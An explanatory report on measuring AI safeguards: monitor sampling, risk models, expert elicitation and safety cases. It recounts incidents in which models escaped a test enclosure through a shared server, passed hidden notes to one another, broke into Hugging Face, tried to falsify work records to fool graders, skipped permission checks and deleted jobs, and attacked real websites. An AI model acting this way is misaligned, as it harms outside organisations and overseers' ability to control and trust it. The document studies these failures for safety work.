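A developer can easily count how much traffic bypasses a layer, but u is a share of *harmful* demands. If 1% of traffic takes an unprotected route, but attackers know about it and send a fifth of their requests that way, u is 20%. For the same reason, nobody can calculate u for Anthropic's outage from the 133 million exchanges without knowing how many harmful requests the contractors sent and how many arrived through Anthropic's other products.

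### Monitors that read a sample

A developer may decide that it costs too much to have a monitor read everything a model does, and let it read a random sample instead. Suppose the monitor reads a share c of the actions and recognises a harmful one with probability d. The chance that it catches any single harmful action is cd, and the chance that it catches at least one of n is

1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ

With invented values of 1% for c, 0.8 for d and 100 harmful actions, the chance is

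1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Doubling the sample to 2% would raise this to 80%, while a monitor that detected every harmful action in the current 1% sample would raise it only to 63%.

The formula assumes that the monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching a harmful action each time. But it might always catch four out of five kinds of harmful action and never catch the fifth. Its average test score and its chance of catching a single action would be the same, but repetition would raise the chance of detection by less.

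| Harmful actions | Fresh 80% chance each time | One kind in five never recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| 100 | 55% | 51% |
| 400 | 96% | 79% |

In the second case the chance can never rise above 80%, however long the model misbehaves.

Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against persistent misbehaviour but a very poor one against a single irreversible act. It also gives no protection to uses outside the sample. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not monitor, gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs.

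Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record of what the agent was doing. The gap in coverage prevented anyone from stopping the deletion and left Anthropic without the evidence to tell whether it was a mistake or misalignment.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

OpenAI had a much better record of what its models did in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said in an August technical report that the models were taking a test of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. Of the two models involved, a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

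For the test, OpenAI had removed the classifiers, standing instructions, and automatic review that protect its products. The remaining protection came from the models' alignment, the isolation of the test environment, and monitoring by security tools and staff.

Isolation failed at an internal server that the test environments shared. None of the environments had a direct internet connection, but they could all fetch software from this server. Models began to leave one another notes on it, and later they used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Giving each model its own environment provided little protection because models in many of them could get out through the same server. The models' attempts were also not independent, because the notes let them use one another's discoveries.

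Alignment failed because the models cheated on the test, guessing that Hugging Face might hold the answers and going to look for them. OpenAI later found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training, when some models got credit for answers they obtained by exploiting their environment.

Tasks that may have been impossible made this worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their notes, so models were nearly fifty times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. An experimenter who checked the enclosure with only solvable tasks would probably have seen much less of this behaviour.

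The monitoring did produce warnings, well before the break-in.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw a model using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not understand that models were communicating |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and staff traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
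| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared server | Staff found that models had taken control of it, shut it down and fixed the known flaws; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

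The models compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, after the first three warnings. People had seen parts of the problem but didn't connect them, or decided that the test could go on, so detection was not the weakest layer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

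Some defences worked, at least for a while. OpenAI's network controls blocked one model's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the model then got out through the shared server. Hugging Face's permissions stopped one agent from extending its access further. Some models tried to alter the records of their work to fool the automatic graders, but OpenAI found no case where this changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

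Hugging Face itself also detected and responded to the intrusion, according to its statement in the AI Incident Database. By then models had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, but warns that this doesn't prove the models couldn't have made one.

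In one case OpenAI may have been lucky. A model replaced a trusted file on the internal server with its own version. That version would have run automatically if another job had fetched it, but OpenAI found no sign that any did.

### Would the production safeguards have prevented it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which is a narrower claim than saying they would have prevented it. The evidence differs for each safeguard.

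OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the models' answers in this test as high risk. That is probably true, but the test asks for working attacks on software, so a good classifier should flag an honest attempt too. Flagging the answers therefore wouldn't show that the classifiers can tell the assigned attack from a break-in at another company. The classifiers might also have missed how the problem began in May, when one model tried to get internet access while completing a spreadsheet and another left a note asking for a missing protein file.

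OpenAI's coding product uses standing instructions and software that tell a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, they reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But the test involved many runs, and a single escape could help all the other models. If the share of runs with such an attack fell from 10% to 0.1%, a thousand independent runs would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

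OpenAI also applied its automatic reviewer to some of the recorded runs, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The reviewer can block an action or ask the user to confirm it, so it might have interrupted the attack at several points. But the models in those runs had not faced a reviewer, and because they persistently looked for ways around their restrictions, they might have behaved differently if one had kept stopping them.

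The claim about detection is plausible, and the same safeguards would probably have stopped many of the individual attempts, but it is much less certain that they would have stopped all of them. OpenAI's staff had traced the suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and let it continue, which shows that detecting an activity does not always stop it. The claim also covers only released products, not tests that have to run without the classifiers. OpenAI's report calls for several independent controls for each security goal, covering prevention, detection and damage limitation.

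### Incidents in Anthropic's evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four incidents, all in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

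Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the cyber safeguards its products have. The partner's environment should have been cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models had also been told, falsely, that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

The same mistake therefore weakened two layers. It removed the isolation and made the description false, so a model that would have refused to attack a real company had less reason to hold back. This makes the incidents weaker evidence of misalignment than the events at OpenAI, where models worked to get out. They are just as worrying as evidence about layered defences, because the isolation and the model's restraint both depended on one network setting.

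The AI Security Institute had a related problem in late July, when it gave models internet access on purpose. ai.rud.is reports that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten of the runs a model acted against real targets without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These results were the main reason Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, even though it thought its formal argument probably still supported the lower rating.

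In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that should have required a token or payment, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier ones. They are still useful evidence about the models' own restraint, because in some of them a model worked around a restriction it had met.

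Several of Anthropic's repairs increase coverage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most of the previously uncovered internal agent use, and building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a new classifier to them. The monitoring and the controls reduce u in the coverage formula, and no gain in classifier accuracy could replace them.

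The ways in which developers learned of these failures have something in common.

| Incident | How the developer found out |
| --- | --- |
| Contractors using models outside their assigned work | A tip from an outsider |
| Unmonitored agents deleting jobs | The jobs were missing |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| Attacks during the partner's evaluations | A search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |

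In each of these cases, the developer's monitoring did not lead it to stop the harmful activity in time. The list is biased against monitoring, however, because failures that monitors catch early seldom become well-known incidents. For example, OpenAI's monitors detected the configuration error of September 2026 within 15 minutes.

### What the record leaves out

Incident records contain only the failures that someone found. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi makes this objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model. Anthropic noticed that its models were attacking real websites only after events at another company prompted it to look, so thezvi asks why anyone should be sure it would notice next time.

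Developers could estimate how much they are missing with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two independent searches of the same records find 20 and 15 incidents, with 5 in common. The second search has found a quarter of the first search's incidents, which suggests that it finds about a quarter of all incidents. The estimated total is

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two searches found 30 different incidents between them, so about 30 remain unfound. If the searches tend to miss the same incidents, as two monitors built from similar models might, the true number is higher. Neither search can find an incident that left no record, such as a flag that nobody logged during Anthropic's outage.

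Until September 2026, the lack of public cases was partly due to what companies chose to disclose. That month Anthropic published its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which describes people misusing its models in cases going back to December 2025. One was a blocked request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, quotes the company's warning that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls the report the industry's first known admission that misuse of AI overlaps with the development of biological weapons.

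Anthropic had a good reason not to name the websites in its October account, since naming them could have exposed their weaknesses. But outsiders can't tell how much withheld information would change their conclusions. When Anthropic asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review part of the August Risk Report, Claude objected that the company had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking companies by their number of published incidents would therefore make the most open company look the most dangerous.

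Outside investigators depend on the companies for access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. All three early warnings came before that period, and OpenAI discovered the intrusion after it. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

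Even complete incident lists would not give a failure rate without the number of opportunities for failure. The AI Security Institute's result, 10 of 122 runs or 8%, is close to a failure rate. With so few runs, the true rate for that challenge and mix of models could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts are not comparable, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment. In a letter of 2 September, his office complained that the company had not answered or released the logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

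The absence of a disaster is even weaker evidence. By the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above one a year, and even that assumes that models and attackers stayed the same. The number of serious attempts also matters. If three capable groups have tried to get help with a weapon, and the safeguards miss 30% of such attempts, there is a 34% chance that all three failed. If nobody has tried, the record would be clean even without safeguards. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without classifiers for eleven months, and the company found no clearly concerning misuse from that period, so an equally clean year on a product with classifiers would be little evidence that they work.

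## Risk models and expert estimates

A developer that can't infer its risk from a record without incidents can try to calculate it from how many people will attempt something harmful, how often each layer of defence will miss an attempt, and how often a successful attempt leads to harm. Chemical companies have made such calculations for decades, and several groups have recently adapted them to AI.

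### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident, such as an overfilled tank. They estimate how often the triggering event happens, multiply it by each layer's probability of failing to stop the accident, and compare the result with the frequency their company will tolerate. The inputs are order-of-magnitude estimates, and engineers apply the method to one pair of cause and consequence at a time, according to *LOPA*, a summary from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. The method became popular after a 2001 book.

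The same calculation works for misuse of an AI model. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon.

| Factor | Value | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Access control lets the person in | 0.5 | 500 |
| Classifier misses the requests | 0.02 | 10 |
| Enforcement closes the account too late | 0.3 | 3 |
| A person who gets help causes a disaster | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

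The result is 0.0003 disasters a year, or about one every 3,300 years. If the developer's limit is one every 1,000 years, the safeguards pass easily.

Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* warns that engineers may multiply in this way only if the events are independent. Suppose that a single fault disables both the classifier and enforcement 10% of the time, perhaps because enforcement relies on the classifier's flags. During the fault, 500 people a year get help instead of 3, so the total is

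0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.1 × (500 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0053

This rate is one disaster in about 190 years, which is about eighteen times the first estimate and five times the limit. The fault accounts for 95% of it. Halving the classifier's miss probability would reduce the total rate by less than 3%, while halving the time the fault is present would reduce it by 47%. A fault that is present 10% of the time is plausible, given that Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

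A chemical company can look up how often its valves stick. The AI developer can measure the classifier's miss probability by red-teaming, and can test access control and enforcement to some extent. But it has to guess the number of serious attempts, because some of them will look like ordinary use, and it has no data on how often someone the model has helped would cause a disaster. If the developer puts that probability at 0.0001 and it is really 0.001, the risk is ten times higher than estimated, however carefully the developer tested the classifier.

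### Searching for scenarios with probabilistic risk assessment

Layer of protection analysis starts with a scenario that somebody has already identified. Probabilistic risk assessment covers many scenarios and adds up or compares their risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a procedure for AI models, with a spreadsheet to guide the assessors.

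1. Go through a list of a model's characteristics in four categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its connections to the world and the parts of society it could affect.
2. For each characteristic, imagine it at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. Consider both harm from doing a dangerous thing well and harm from doing a useful thing badly.
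3. Write out the chain of events from the characteristic to the harm, working forwards from the model and backwards from the damage.
4. Place the harm in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood. The likelihood bands run from better than one in ten to less than one in a trillion.
5. Look up the combination in a table that gives a risk level from 0 to 9.

To estimate the likelihood of harm, assessors divide the chain of events leading to it into conditional steps. They might multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. Each probability takes the earlier steps as given, so the steps don't have to be independent, but assessors do have to know how they affect one another.

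Measurements can inform the estimates for some steps. If red-teamers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, an assessor can use that rate as partial evidence of how likely someone is to evade the safeguards, after considering how closely the test resembled the scenario. Estimates for the later steps, in which damage spreads through a hospital system or a financial market, depend almost entirely on judgement. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the procedure is to use the highest well-supported estimate.

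The summary also reports the highest risk level in each group, so that averaging doesn't hide an alarming scenario. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a group with ten scenarios at level 6 gets the same score as a group with one. A developer checking whether its total risk is below a limit has to use the separate count of scenarios.

### Dollar estimates for AI-assisted cyberattacks

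Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, replaced the bands with estimates in dollars. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

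The team first estimated these quantities for a world without useful AI, using police reports, security companies' data and news coverage. It divided the chance of success into steps from a public catalogue of what attackers do. Experts then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, so that anyone could later use a new model's score to find the estimated risk.

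A computer simulation combined the answers by repeatedly picking one expert at random, drawing a value from that expert's range for each quantity, and multiplying the values. Taking all the values in a run from one expert preserves the effect of that expert's optimism or pessimism. Suppose one expert thinks each of three steps succeeds 10% of the time and another thinks 50%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 0.1% and 12.5%, which average 6.3%. Averaging their estimates for each step first would give 30% per step, and only 2.7% for the whole attack.

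Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 people and nine accepted. A full set of answers was 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a reason. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts.

With the AI of late 2025, estimated damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still with an AI that could solve every problem in the benchmarks. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage all contributed to the increase, in proportions that varied by scenario. The largest increase at 2025 capabilities was for amateur phishing, but this is one of the less reliable results because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

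In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Claude's written explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from how its estimates expressed uncertainty. For example, a baseline might give a 90% chance that the typical attack costs $1 million and a 10% chance that it costs $100 million, for an average of $10.9 million. An estimate of "$1 million to $3 million", with a midpoint of $2 million, doubles the most likely figure but cuts the average by about four-fifths because it leaves out the $100 million case.

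The benchmark scores and some of the baseline figures are measurements, but the link between solving a hacking problem and succeeding at a crime is always a judgement. The risk models also leave out the developer's safeguards, because the team thought determined attackers could get past them. Murray and colleagues explain that an analyst could include safeguards as one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI model. If that probability were 30%, about 30% of the extra damage from AI would remain. This single number would cover all the layers of safeguards and would have to come from tests of the whole stack.

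Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions. In 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* nonetheless moved their method closer to that use by applying it to cyberattacks and biological weapons, to turn companies' differing thresholds into comparable limits on expected harm. It uses results from cyber ranges, which resemble real attacks more closely than separate hacking problems do. But a limit depends on the absolute size of an estimate, which the 2025 work supports least.

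### From red-teaming hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models safeguards as a source of delay. People who want to cause harm will keep trying for only a limited time, so time spent evading a classifier leaves them less time to work on the weapon.

First, red-teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each additional answer takes. Experts separately estimate a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time with an unprotected model. If r requests take r/Q days with the unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

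p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. The developer calculates the expected yearly harm by averaging the chance of success over the lengths of time novices are willing to spend, then multiplying by the number of attempts a year and the damage per success.

In an invented example, there are 20 attempts a year, a novice who completes the work has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $1 billion of damage.

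| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected damage a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 120 | 2% | $20 million |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 40% | $400 million |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 5% | $50 million |

The protected model adds $30 million a year to the risk that existed anyway, compared with $380 million for the unprotected one.

This approach avoids one problem with layer of protection analysis. The red-teamers attack refusal training and the classifiers together, so the time they take already reflects any weakness the layers share. The developer accounts for account bans separately, because banning the red-teamers would interrupt the experiment. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time a separate team needed to get a new one.

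Only the evasion time is measured directly. Tests of the model's abilities inform the estimate of what it can do without safeguards, and experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the chance of success without AI and how long people persist. If 10% of novices instead of 5% would persist for 90 days, the added risk rises from $30 million to $80 million with no change in the red-teaming results.

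The basic model also assumes that attempts are independent, which a universal jailbreak violates because one person can find it and many can use it. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a sudden collapse of all the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit, since a novice's project takes months, and the developer had promised to respond within one month. That month begins when the developer notices the problem, so if the collapse went unnoticed for long enough, risk could pass the limit before the developer responded. The argument also fails for harms that need only a few requests. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think it is generally better than having no model.

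### How much experts disagree

SaferAI tried out its approach to expert judgement in an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Two panels estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with help from AIs at five levels of ability, given that the chance without AI was 25%. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared the panels and found that their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average.

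A gap of that size matters more in a calculation with many steps. If one panel gives each of six steps a 50% probability and the other gives each 33%, their estimates for the whole attack differ by a factor of about twelve.

The nine experts in the ransomware study agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts furthest from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from almost none (0.08) to strong (0.8). One expert's estimate was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently made without taking the baseline into account.

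Larger panels have a different problem with combining answers about overlapping risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. They put it at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. If the areas were independent, this would imply at least an 85% chance of a catastrophe in one of them, but if a single event would count in all 18, the overall chance could be as low as 10%. With practical safeguards in place, the experts still put the chance above 10% in five areas, including weapons and cyberattacks, and above 5% in all 24.

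### Calibration and artificial experts

An expert is calibrated if things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Organisers of expert panels in other fields sometimes ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the people who do well. They hope that someone who is calibrated on those questions will also be calibrated on the ones nobody can check.

Lorenz and Fritz looked for such evidence using language models instead of people. Five copies of a model, each given a different professional background, made estimates and explained their reasons. In the full procedure, they then read a summary of the group's views and revised their answers. For the questions with known answers, the researchers hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for the two leading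 models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

This is good evidence that the models can estimate benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate how many criminals will use an AI, because knowing how strong various AI agents are doesn't help much with that. When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions on two of the three benchmarks had no useful relation to the actual scores. On one benchmark, the largest error was for an agent better than any the panel had seen, which is the situation a developer faces when it is about to release its strongest model yet. The ranges that the artificial experts called plausible contained the actual score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

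Comparison with human estimates can't settle the matter either. GPT-5.1's estimates for the malware questions were 5 points from one human panel's, but the two human panels disagreed, so an estimator close to one must be far from the other. In the ransomware study, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues accept that their eight other risk models may therefore underestimate the risk.

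Artificial experts, like layers of defence, can share a cause of error. On the ransomware questions, when one model played different roles, its first estimates were 2.4 points apart, but only 0.5 points apart after discussion. Estimates from different models playing the same role were still 4.4 points apart after discussion. Agreement among five copies of one model is closer to one opinion than to five, so an analyst who treats it as grounds for confidence will report too narrow a range.

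The clearest benefits are speed and ease of repetition. A three-round human study typically takes three to four months, by which time a developer may have released another model. Lorenz and Fritz also traced one odd result to an ambiguous question. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000. Most of the artificial experts had multiplied the two figures, but the question was about the second alone. The researchers reworded the question and repeated the exercise, which would have been harder with a human panel, and GPT-5.1's answers were then within 6% of the human median.

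### Numbers or hazard analysis

Murray and colleagues argue that a developer who does not estimate risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether the reduction is enough. Numbers also make disagreements specific. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different levels of risk in mind, and writing down 0.02 and 0.3 for the same layer would show them what to investigate.

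Critics argue that a calculated frequency looks like knowledge when it is mostly guesswork, and that the calculation leaves out the way many accidents happen. The engineer Nancy Leveson, the best-known proponent of an alternative, argues that an accident can occur in a complex system even when every part works as intended, because the parts interact in a way nobody planned for. An analyst who assigns a failure probability to each part will miss such an accident.

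Leveson and her colleague John Thomas developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to look for these interactions. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes how it grew out of a wider move in safety engineering towards studying software, equipment and people together. It has four stages:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what information each controller receives.
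3. For every control action, ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late.
4. Work out why a controller might do that, including any false belief about the state of the system.

In OpenAI's cyber evaluations, failing to stop the test after a genuine warning is unsafe. Staff might let it continue because, for example, they believe the activity is part of the authorised test. Something close to this happened on 27 June 2026, when staff let the test continue after a security tool's warning. A layer of protection analysis would have counted the security tool as a success. An analyst using STPA would have been led to examine the staff's decision, although the right answer is easier to find in hindsight.

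Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published outline of a safety argument for controlling an AI model. He found causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss, and he recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations. He compared STPA only with unstructured analysis, so his results do not show that it would find more than a careful probabilistic assessment.

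Supporters of numerical estimates have an answer to each criticism. Wisakanto and colleagues answer the charge of false precision by pointing to their wide bands, and they would rather have a mediocre answer to the right question than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Wide bands show the uncertainty, but it still grows when the estimates for each step are multiplied. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

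To model interactions, analysts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it. In the invented misuse case, the fault would be one event with arrows to both the classifier and enforcement. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, see the ability to represent interactions as an advantage over simpler models, but they also describe limits. The number of probabilities needed grows quickly with the number of influences, so an event with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, as when attackers respond to a new defence and the developer responds to them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues report that most current risk models assume that the inputs are independent.

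The critics' strongest reply is that an analyst can only add an arrow for an interaction that someone has thought of. STPA has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because its questions are systematic but people still have to answer them. It also produces a long list of possible problems without showing which matter most. *From Silos to Systems* points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what counts as unsafe, such as a plane crash, whereas people often disagree about this for AI.

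The two methods are more useful together than either side's criticisms suggest. STPA could reveal that the classifier and enforcement depend on the same setting, and the multiplication then shows that this raises the risk eighteenfold. This ratio is much more trustworthy than either of the frequencies it compares, because the number of attempts and the chance of harm appear in both calculations and cancel out. A developer could be wrong about them by a factor of a hundred and still get the same ratio. Risk models are therefore better suited to choosing between two sets of safeguards than to showing that one of them meets a limit on harm, which would require the inputs that nobody can measure.

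Testing whole risk models against real events will be difficult. Jackson and colleagues note that reports of damage vary widely between sources, and that estimates of the harm AI adds will lose their baseline as more attackers use AI without anyone knowing. But some of the inputs can be checked. A developer can forecast how many jailbreaks outsiders will report next quarter, how long each repair will take and how often a layer will be out of service, then compare the forecasts with the results. If those forecasts are regularly wrong, there is little reason to trust the same people's estimates of quantities that cannot be checked.

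## Safety cases and what outside reviewers made of them

A developer that can't measure every input to a risk calculation can still write down why it believes a system is safe, so that others can look for mistakes. Engineers in hazardous industries call this document a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that a safety case applies to use in a particular setting and that whoever writes it must be able to defend it.

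### How a safety case differs from a risk number

At the top of a safety case is a claim, such as "releasing this model will not help beginners break into company networks". The developer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. An invented case might need four:

1. A beginner can't break into a typical network without completing one particular difficult step.
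2. The model failed at that step in every test.
3. The testers brought out nearly everything the model can do.
4. Nobody can cheaply add the missing ability after release.

The test results are evidence for claim 2. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the four claims to the top-level claim, and it fails if any of the four is false. A security expert who knows a way around the difficult step can reject the conclusion without disputing the test results.

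A bare number is harder to challenge than a safety case. Someone who hears that a model causes 0.0003 disasters a year can't tell which assumptions matter unless the analyst publishes them. But a developer can compare a number with a limit, whereas a claim that a model is "acceptably safe" means little until somebody decides what is acceptable. A safety case can also contain a number, as Clymer and colleagues' argument about misuse does.

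*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Two years later, the leading companies are writing documents that come close to safety cases.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases. The July intrusion at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, which is a good reason to start producing such documents before release.

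OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is close to Downer's point about stable designs, since a safety argument for one AI model may not hold for the next.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes what the documents have to cover. For alignment, the developer should review its training data, fix tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. For isolation, it should keep red-teaming the enclosures and store records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

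The guidelines also require another member of staff to write a dissent report once the training team has finished its safety case. The report sets out any holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

Several vetoes don't necessarily provide several layers of protection. The leaders all read the same documents, so they could all miss a danger that the documents leave out. Each might also rely on the others to object, the diffused responsibility Sagan described among guards. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and by counting safety in performance reviews. Everyone with a veto still works for a company that wants the run to succeed. As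 a partial check, the guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify the argument.

A safety case can also go out of date during a run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run. After a serious misalignment incident, researchers should experiment to find the root cause, and the company should publish the results so that other developers could learn from them. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it announced them.

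### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a worked example of such an argument. Its 186 pages cover the company's models as of 15 July. The misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, which appears more powerful and which Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

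A model with powerful access inside an organisation could deliberately tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. A model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it, plant hidden weaknesses in code, or poison the data that will train its successors. It might also copy itself to outside computers, run without authorisation inside the company, or undermine another AI developer or a government.

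Anthropic then sorts misalignment that arises naturally into three kinds. Known misalignment is misbehaviour that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

risk = likelihood × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

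The total for the eight pathways is the sum of the three products. Anthropic supports the terms with numbered claims and rates them in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
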